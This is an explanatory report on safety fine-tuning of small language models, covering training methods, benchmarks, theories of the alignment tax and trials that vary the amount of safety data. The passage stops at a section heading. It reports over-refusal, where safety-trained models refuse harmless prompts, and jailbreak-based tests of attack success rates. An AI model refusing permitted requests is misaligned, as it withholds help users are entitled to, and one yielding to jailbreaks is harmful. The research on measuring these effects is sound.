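# Safety fine-tuning of small language models and its effect on general benchmark performance

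## Small models, safety training and the tests used to judge them

A small language model has up to about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) and can usually run on a phone, a laptop or a single cheap processor. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model not to help with harmful requests, using examples of safe answers or pairs of answers with one marked as better. The model may also lose some knowledge or reasoning skill, and it may start to refuse harmless questions, which is known as over-refusal. A developer preparing to release a 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore needs to know how many safety examples to use and how much they might weaken the model's other abilities.

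### What counts as small, and why people use it

The 4-billion-parameter limit is a convention. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, chose it for a study of 26 models while noting that the field has no agreed cut-off. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting a model into a mobile app, sets the ceiling at 3 billion. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) puts the published ceilings at roughly 5 to 10 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model without a number, as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. A finding about "small models" may therefore rest on a model twice the size of the largest one that Shaik and colleagues tested.

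People deploy these models mainly because they can run on the user's device. *As We May Search* (2026) reports that Chrome ships Google's Gemini Nano to summarise text locally and that Apple Intelligence runs its models on the device. Even modest hardware is fast enough. In the tests in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a 360-million-parameter model finished a short text-extraction task in about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor with no graphics card. Private text can stay on the device, though logging and telemetry may still expose it. The provider also pays for fewer servers. The developer's model, at 1.5 billion parameters, is a typical size. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B among the models suited to phones, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) lists versions of Alibaba's newer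 Qwen3.5 range at 0.8, 2 and 4 billion.

Running a model offline also removes a safeguard. A company that serves a model from its own computers can log requests and filter answers, but it can do neither when the model runs on a phone in airplane mode. Any protection against harmful answers must then come from the model's weights, and it is often weak. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters and found that 37.3% gave harmful answers to more than half of a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

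### From raw text to refusals

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili trained Index-1.9B, a model with 1.9 billion parameters. The team first pretrained the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 2.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text, which took 128 processors about 28 days. Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, but the resulting "base" model continues text and does not dependably answer requests. The next step was therefore instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Li and colleagues filtered more than ten million such pairs down to fewer than 100,000. They then trained the model on over 100,000 preference pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety.

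Index-1.9B combined safety training with other aims in one stage, whereas many experiments add safety as a separate last step, after the model has learned to follow instructions. Either way, the developer controls two quantities that are easy to confuse. The safety data volume is the number of safety examples or preference pairs in the training, and the safety share is the fraction of the training mixture that they make up. A thousand refusals have the same volume whether they are used alone or mixed with 99,000 ordinary examples, but their share drops from 100% to 1%.

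Fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a graphics processor, according to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, so the developer's main concern is which abilities the model loses.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the weights to raise

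$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer so far. Developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum. Nothing in this objective refers to harm. A refusal is one more answer to copy, and the model has to pick up from the data alone which features of a prompt call for one.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses people's comparisons of answers as well as their demonstrations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that score well. This last stage usually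 includes a KL penalty, a term that helps keep the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The method works on small models. Labelers preferred the answers of the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** aims at the same target without a reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, reward minus KL penalty, whose best possible solution has a known formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, times a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt compete, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that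 a developer can compute directly from preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \quad \text{where } d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all such triples in the data.
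- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the fixed reference model.
- $d(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began.
- $d(y_l)$ measures the same for the rejected answer.
- $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays tied to the reference, with larger values holding it tighter.
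- $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1 that the preferred answer wins.

The two models are identical at the start, so $d(y_w)$ and $d(y_l)$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Li and colleagues used. The loss depends only on the difference between $d(y_w)$ and $d(y_l)$, so it can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster. Each pair affects the weights in proportion to how wrongly the model currently ranks its two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

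**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the memory needed for any of this training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learn a correction to it, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one, and they share a small inner dimension $r$, called the rank. In a model with layers 2,048 units wide, such as Index-1.9B, a square weight matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it holds 32,768, under 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the developer can add the correction to the original weights so that it doesn't slow the model down in use. The low rank also limits the kinds of change that training can make, so LoRA may affect the side effects of training as well as its memory use.

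### What a safety example looks like

Li and colleagues show two answers to a question about how to create a harmful computer virus. The first is a bare refusal, with an apology and an invitation to ask something else but no reason. The second declines to give steps and explains that viruses damage systems and steal information and that spreading them is illegal. It also suggests antivirus software, caution with unknown links and regular backups.

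Li and colleagues compared human-written refusals with refusals the model wrote itself after a hidden instruction told it to refuse. When they used the human-written refusals as the preferred answers in DPO, the model refused more often and suffered catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. They report that the self-written refusals had neither effect. They argue that the model was unlikely to produce the stock phrases in the human-written refusals, so training had to change the model a lot to make them likely. That is plausible, but they give no figures for the comparison, and in their printed example the self-written refusal gives reasons while the human-written one does not. The benefit may therefore come from giving reasons or from familiar wording.

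The other important form pairs a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one with an ordinary helpful answer rather than a refusal, such as "How do I remove a computer virus?" followed by instructions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used a larger model to produce prompts of this kind, rewriting short prompts from a safety dataset into harmless requests that kept the same sentence frame and, where it sounded natural, the same sensitive words. Without them, the safety data would have paired short "Write..." or "Explain..." requests almost entirely with refusals. A model that copies answers could then learn to refuse requests because they are short.

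The same material can be used for DPO. *How I Aligned Your Model* sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model being trained. When the samples included both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the two were paired, with the refusal as the preferred answer.

### Tests of ability

Four tests recur in research on how much general performance models lose in safety training. One is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which measures knowledge. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and set aside 14,079 of them as the test. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The prompt often includes up to five solved examples, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest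 probability. In 2020 a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 25.9%, no better than guessing. Index-1.9B's base model scores 52.5%. A test can show a loss only in a model that scored above chance before safety training, as small models now do.

GSM8K consists of school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one example from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), the model must work out how many sodas are left from three 12-packs after a party. *LoKiFormer* (2026) gives the split as 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. The model writes out a solution but is graded only on the final number, so guessing scores close to zero. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to state the answer without any working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Training on short answers could therefore lower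 a GSM8K score by shortening the working, even if the model's arithmetic were unharmed.

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. The model is given the start of a scene and picks the most likely continuation from four options, so random guessing scores 25%. For example, if a woman sits down at a piano, the right ending might have her set her fingers on the keys. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used a model to generate the wrong endings and kept those that other models misclassified as correct. People still got over 95% of the questions right, while the best models at the time scored below 48%. *Rethinking the Instruction Quality* (2023) reports that the dataset has about 70,000 questions. The answers to the official test set are private, so researchers generally report results on the validation set of about 10,000.

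HumanEval tests programming with 164 hand-written Python problems, with an average of 7.7 automatic checks per problem (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). A solution counts only if it passes every check, and guessing scores effectively zero. Index-1.9B's score of 18.9% corresponds to 31 solved problems, and each problem accounts for 0.6 percentage points.

### Tests of safety and over-refusal

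The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts tried that draw a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. The widely used version of HarmBench, which Shaik and colleagues ran, has 400 such prompts. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that StrongREJECT has 313 questions, most of them written by hand.

A crude way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. Yi and colleagues found that this inflated the attack success rate (ASR) of small models, which sometimes replied with text unrelated to the question, so they used a separate 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. In the HarmBench version that Shaik and colleagues used, the judge gives 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a refusal and 0.5 for a reply that neither complies nor refuses.

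Unlike MMLU, these tests have no chance level, but a useless model can still do very well on them by refusing every request, which gives it an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. XSTest and OR-Bench detect this by measuring the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, so a model that refuses everything gets the worst possible score, 100%. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but are not, and a harder subset of about 1,000.

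### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses through alignment training, a name that Ouyang and colleagues applied to drops on HellaSwag and a few other tests. When the training is for safety, researchers also call it the safety tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

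Here $\Phi$ is the score on a general benchmark, and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the weights before and after safety training. A fall from 52 to 50 on MMLU is a tax of 2 points, and a negative tax means the score rose.

Whether performance appears to fall or rise depends on the benchmark. Li and colleagues scored Index-1.9B before and after its DPO stage on an in-house test with a maximum score of 3. Knowledge fell slightly from 2.218 to 2.123, which they treat as no real change, while writing rose from 2.469 to 2.593 and the average rose slightly from 2.295 to 2.318. These changes cannot be attributed to safety training alone, because the same stage also trained writing and instruction following.

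The measured effect of safety fine-tuning also depends on which model counts as "before". Sun and colleagues write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the pretrained model, but their experiments start from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that already follow instructions. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues mixed 7% instruction data into the last phase of pretraining, and MMLU rose from 43.8 to 51.2 while HellaSwag fell from 63.2 to 57.8. Shifts of that size could easily hide the effect of training on a few thousand refusals. For a developer with a finished 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sensible baseline is that model just before the safety data is added.

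Over-refusal needs its own measurement because a drop in multiple-choice scores can fail to reflect it at all. Under the scoring that Hendrycks and colleagues set out for MMLU, the evaluator compares the probabilities of four letters and takes the highest, so the model cannot decline to answer. A model could refuse half of all harmless requests in conversation and keep its MMLU score. On GSM8K and HumanEval, where the model has to write an answer, a refusal counts as a mistake.

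## What theory says about why safety training could cost general ability

The alignment tax is a difference between two benchmark scores, a definition that doesn't explain why teaching a model to refuse would affect its arithmetic. Training might push the weights in a direction that harms other skills, or a small model might have to overwrite old knowledge to learn new behaviour. The safety data might also contradict the ordinary data on similar prompts. But safety training seems to alter mainly the opening words of an answer, which suggests the model would lose almost no general ability. The developer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model would act differently depending on which of these accounts is right.

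### One training step

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. In SFT, the loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the desired answers. The gradient of a loss shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so a training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the safety loss and $\eta$ is the step size, one step changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_s$.

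A general loss $L_g$, measured on ordinary text or questions, depends on the same weights and so changes too. For a small step, the change is roughly the general gradient $g_g$ multiplied entry by entry with the step and summed:

$$L_g(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_g(\theta) \;\approx\; g_g \cdot \Delta\theta \;=\; -\eta\, (g_g \cdot g_s)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a safety gradient of $(3, 1)$, a general gradient of $(-1, 1)$ and a step size of 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -2$, so a safety training step raises the general loss by 0.2. The same step lowers the safety loss by $0.1 \times (3^2 + 1^2) = 1$. The conflict comes entirely from the first weight, whose change adds 0.3 to the general loss, while the change in the second subtracts 0.1. If the general gradient were $(1, 1)$, the dot product would be 4 and the general loss would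 fall by 0.4, which is a negative tax.

Each ability has its own gradient, so training on the same batch of refusals can lower one benchmark score and raise another. Sun and colleagues used this formula to build a training method that removes the part of each safety step that conflicts with general ability. They treat interference between gradients as one cause of the loss of general ability, along with poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes.

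### When the general gradient is close to zero

The formula covers a single small step from a point where the general loss still has a slope. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that long pretraining makes the gradient of the pretraining loss small. The dot product is then small whichever way the safety step points, and the next term of the expansion takes over:

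$$L_g(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_g(\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2\,\kappa$$

Here $\|\Delta\theta\|$ is the distance the weights move, and $\kappa$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward in the direction of that movement. In the two-weight example the squared distance is $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.1$. With a curvature of 4, the general loss rises by 0.2 even if its gradient is zero. Doubling the step would raise the loss by 0.8, whereas the first-order formula predicts only 0.4. A finished chat model has already moved away from its pretrained weights, so both terms probably matter for the developer.

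Watts and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models of 20 to 150 million parameters with a method that favours flat regions of the loss. Flatter 60-million-parameter models forgot less in fine-tuning than ordinary ones with the same pretraining loss. Applying the method late in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model reduced forgetting from later training on mathematics by 31%. They did not test safety data, but the argument applies to any fine-tuning that changes the weights.

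Curvature also means that training can do harm even if its first step does not. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, where ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety. If safety depends on $d$ sensitive directions among $n$ weights, a random update has about $d/n$ of its squared length in those directions. That fraction is larger in a small model, but for a thousand directions and 1.5 billion weights it is still under one in a million. Real updates are not random, however, and they prove that, under their assumptions, curvature can bend the training path into the sensitive directions even when the first step avoids them. Consistent with this, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that choosing harmless examples with little gradient conflict reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. These results leave open whether general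 ability is equally exposed during safety training, since it may not depend on so few directions.

### Shared directions inside the model

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) applies the same geometry to the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes as it reads text, instead of to the weights. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each ability to another. The tax rate for an ability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction.

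Suppose the angle between the safety and ability directions is 120 degrees, so that the cosine is $-0.5$ and the tax rate, its square, is 0.25, and a KL penalty limits the total shift to one unit. Moving straight along the safety direction gains one unit of safety and loses half a unit of the ability. Moving only along the part of the safety direction that is perpendicular to the ability gains $\sqrt{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.87$ units of safety and loses none of the ability. So even with a sizeable overlap, most of the safety gain could come without any loss of ability. The name "tax rate" is a little misleading, because squaring removes the cosine's sign. An angle of 60 degrees also gives a rate of 0.25, but in that case the ability improves along with safety.

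Young's theory also predicts that small models lose more general ability to safety training. A narrower representation has to pack unrelated features closer together. If they are packed at random, $m'$ unrelated abilities add about $m'/d$ to the tax rate in a model of width $d$. A hundred such abilities would add 4.9 percentage points at a width of 2,048 and 2.4 at 4,096. Related abilities, such as knowing chemistry and knowing how to make dangerous compounds, would overlap at any width. The advantage of larger models disappears if the number of abilities grows as fast as the width. Young reports no experiments, and real models do not pack features at random.

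Some evidence suggests that safety and other abilities share directions in the weights of small models. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models with 1, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on safe answers and recorded which directions in the weights changed most. They then trained the models further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the harmfulness, than keeping an equally large part in random directions. The directions that safety training uses therefore affect the model's behaviour in general. That makes interference plausible, but changes in shared directions can also improve an ability.

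### Running out of room

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a small model can lose knowledge because it is full. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) puts the storage limit at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put it at about 3.6 bits. On those estimates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold between 3 and 5.4 billion bits, or 375 to 675 megabytes. If pretraining has used up that space, the model can absorb new information only by overwriting some of the old.

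This gives a lower bound on forgetting. A model with no spare capacity must get worse on the old data if it learns the new data well, however carefully the developer trains it. The bound is an empirical claim, not a theorem. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned 6-million-parameter models on Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Among models of different sizes with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

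A small model would reach the bound sooner because storage grows with the number of parameters, and developers often train small models on enormous amounts of text. Marek and colleagues give 7 to 20 tokens per parameter as the efficient amount for pretraining, and up to 60,000 for models meant to run with little compute. Index-1.9B was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,470 per parameter.

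Three assumptions stand between this argument and a prediction about refusals:

- Pretraining has nearly filled the model. Marek and colleagues infer this from model size and pretraining loss and do not measure the stored information directly.
- Results from tiny models carry over. Most of their models have at most 46 million parameters, and only one experiment uses a model with a billion.
- The new behaviour takes up a meaningful amount of space.

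The last assumption looks doubtful for safety training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that adapts an existing model to a task, counting any data or weights it contains. For models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, programs of as little as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some tasks. That is about 1.2 million bits, or 0.04% of the lower storage estimate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the figure for safety could differ. Ordinary fine-tuning may also store much more information in the weights than the task requires. Models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, far more than models with later training.

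Some results that suggest a model has run out of capacity could instead arise because longer pretraining makes it more sensitive to changes in its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens ended up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a science test. They did not find that longer pretraining led to worse results in a 7-billion-parameter model. In separate experiments, they added random noise to the weights of much smaller models, and the noise did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Because noise contains nothing to learn, they attribute the damage to growing sensitivity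 to any change in the weights. The capacity argument could still account for this if models with less spare capacity tolerate less noise. It is harder to reconcile that argument with Watts and colleagues' finding that models of the same size and pretraining loss forget different amounts.

### When the two kinds of data disagree

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the training data. It models a company that fine-tunes an already safe model for a task such as coding, the reverse of adding safety to a capable model. The company can protect safety in one of two ways.

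**A constraint on the loss** mixes safety examples into the training. The model minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the safety loss, where a larger $\lambda$ gives safety more weight. Chen and colleagues bound the capability gap $G_f$, the amount by which the model's task loss exceeds the lowest achievable value:

$$G_f \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

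The sum runs over prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is prompt $x$'s share of the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the safety answers to $x$ differ from the task answers. If 2% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, with a divergence of 3 on each, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the gap is at most $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 3 = 0.03$. If the datasets share no prompts, or give the same answers to the prompts they share, the bound is zero. A second bound, on the loss of safety, shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and as the safety examples more closely resemble those that originally made the model safe.

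**A constraint on the parameters** needs no safety data. The company keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the safe model's, so safety can worsen by at most that distance times a constant for how steeply the safety loss changes nearby. Performance on the task improves by an amount that depends on the gradient of the task loss at the starting point. The published bound on this improvement omits the permitted distance, even though the model cannot improve if its weights cannot change. The proof works only if the distance is large enough for a full gradient step.

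The bounds for the loss constraint assume that log-probabilities stay bounded, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the model can represent the desired answers. The proof of the capability bound also relies on an ideal model that gives the task answers on every task prompt and the safety answers everywhere else. A small model might not have the capacity to separate the two kinds of prompts, so it could lose capability even without shared prompts. The bound also counts only identical prompts, but over-refusal often comes from prompts that are merely similar. The bounds for the parameter constraint instead assume that the losses change smoothly near the safe model.

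The algebra does not depend on harm, so it also applies when refusals are the new task and general ability is what the developer wants to protect. Mixing in general examples then protects general ability better the more weight they get and the more closely they resemble the model's earlier training data. Without general examples, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound guarantees no protection, but limiting how far the model's weights move still limits the damage.

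Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a 7-billion-parameter model, using Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of safety data. Fine-tuning on code, which has little in common with Orca's prompts, left the smallest capability gap, while fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset similar to Orca left a larger one. This is consistent with overlap affecting the gap, but code differs from general instructions in many other ways, and the experiment included no refusals.

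### A change in the opening words

Other evidence suggests that safety training may not need to change a model much. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained 7-billion-parameter models with their base versions and found that they differ mainly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a sentence starting "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making such openings more likely.

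Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which almost never show an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes it to the training objective, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. The objective cannot be the whole explanation, since Qi and colleagues extended the change to later tokens by adding examples that recover from a harmful start.

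If safety training mostly changes how responses begin, a few examples should be enough, because the model can already complete a refusal and only has to learn when to start one. The change should also be easy to undo, since later training only has to shift a few early probabilities back. And it should lower most benchmark scores very little. Even MMLU, which is scored on the first output token, where safety training acts, gives the same score when "I" becomes a more likely first word, as long as the letters A to D keep the same order of probability.

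Refusals can lower scores more on GSM8K, where a refusal counts as a wrong answer. An evaluator could check for this by supplying the first words of a normal solution. If the score recovers, the model can still do the arithmetic and was losing points because it began its answers with a refusal.

The finding concerns what the model writes, and a small change in its output does not guarantee a small change in its weights.

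### What experiments can test

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | Abilities whose gradients oppose the safety gradient lose most, and some others improve | Dot products measured during training fail to predict which scores fall |
| Curvature | The cost grows faster than the distance the weights move, and flatter models lose less | Equally long moves cost the same in flat and sharp models |
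| Crowded representations | Within a model family, the avoidable part of the tax shrinks as width grows | Wider models pay as much as narrow ones on every ability |
| Limited storage | Small, heavily pretrained models lose most, and varied new information costs more than repeated refusals | Nearly full models learn varied safety answers without losing knowledge |
| Conflicting data | Refusals to prompts that resemble ordinary requests cost more than refusals to clearly harmful ones | The cost stays the same when the developer removes the overlapping prompts |
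| Changed openings | A few examples suffice, knowledge scores barely move, and later training easily removes the safety | Scores stay low even when the evaluator supplies a normal opening |

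## Trials that vary the amount of safety data

If safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer, a few hundred examples should be enough to teach it. Researchers have tested this by training copies of one model on different amounts of safety data and comparing the results. Their estimates of how many examples are enough range from 50 to several thousand, and in one trial a 1.5-billion-parameter model was still getting safer between 40,000 and 63,000 examples. The trials differ in starting model, data quality, test difficulty and number of training steps, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

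### Where "a few hundred" comes from

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) addressed a problem with how developers were turning open pretrained models into assistants. The developers trained them on helpful answers, with few or no refusals in the data. Bianchi and colleagues read 50 answers that one such assistant gave to malicious instructions and judged 44 of them unsafe.

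"Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal. The harmful instructions came from a public Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies from a model, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. A separate model then scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 4.

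Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Bianchi and colleagues summarise the amount needed as about 3% of the training data, or a few hundred examples. Scores on three multiple-choice tests of reading, elementary science and physical common sense stayed within 0.6 points of those of the model trained without safety data. Results were similar for LLaMA 13B and for Falcon, another 7-billion-parameter model.

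Over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data had too few harmless prompts with alarming words.

The design keeps the length of training almost constant. At one step per batch of 128 examples and four passes through the data, training takes about 625 steps without safety examples and about 690 with 2,000 of them. The fall in harmfulness therefore can't be due to longer training, but it could be due to either the volume or the share of safety data, because the share rose from 0.5% to 9.1% as the volume grew. The trial doesn't show whether 500 safety examples would work as well among 200,000 ordinary ones.

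The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. The number of safety examples is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety if all of them have one form and users write in another.

The result has three gaps for someone with a finished 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. LLaMA had no earlier safety training, the test used only direct requests with no attempt to trick the model, and Bianchi and colleagues did not study whether the number of examples needed depends on model size.

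### From 100 to 63,094 pairs at 1.5 billion parameters

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested a far wider range of data amounts on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused most harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to only 6.1% of the StrongREJECT questions when asked them directly. To make the test harder for the volume trial, they placed every question inside the same jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals. This raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 34.9%.

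The model was trained with DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that gives two answers to each prompt and labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The full training set has 63,094 pairs. A filtered subset has 5,406 pairs, each with one clearly safe answer and one unsafe answer. In the other pairs, both answers may be safe or both may be harmful, so a pair may teach the model only to prefer one harmful answer to another.

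The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on each amount of safety data. The step counts follow from the batch size of 256 and two passes through the data.

| Pairs | Approximate training steps | ASR, unfiltered pairs | ASR, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
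| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 | 40 | 25.0% | |
| 5,406 | 42 to 44 | | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 19.8% | |
| 20,000 | 160 | 16.3% | |
| 40,000 | 310 | 12.2% | |
| 63,094 | 490 | 9.9% | |

StrongREJECT has 313 questions, so an ASR of 34.9% means about 109 harmful answers and an ASR of 0.3% means one. Each doubling of the data lowered the ASR by 3.6 percentage points on average beyond 1,000 unfiltered pairs, and by about 8 points beyond 500 filtered pairs. The ASR was still falling at the largest dataset sizes in both cases, although with filtered pairs it was already close to zero.

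The overall declines are far too large to be noise, but some of the smaller differences probably are noise. Guan and colleagues averaged three runs at 100 and 200 pairs but ran each larger amount only once. The repeated runs differed by about half a point. Runs with more data probably vary more, because 100 or 200 pairs barely change the model, so it gives much the same answers every time. In another of their experiments, which mostly used 1,500 pairs, repeated DPO runs varied by 1.8 points on average, which is more than the drop from 26.3% to 25.0% between 2,000 and 5,000 unfiltered pairs.

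Filtering the pairs helped more than adding to them. Two thousand filtered pairs did about as well as 40,000 unfiltered ones. Training on the 5,406 filtered pairs alone left the ASR at 0.3%, but training on the full set of 63,094, which includes those pairs, left it at 9.9%. Llama-3.1-8B also did worse with the full set, ending at 12.5%, compared with zero for the filtered subset.

The model trained on the 5,406 filtered pairs also gave no harmful answers to the direct questions, and the success rate of a second jailbreak fell from 83.3% to 1.3%. However, the model refused many more harmless prompts. Its MMLU score barely changed.

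### More data also meant more training

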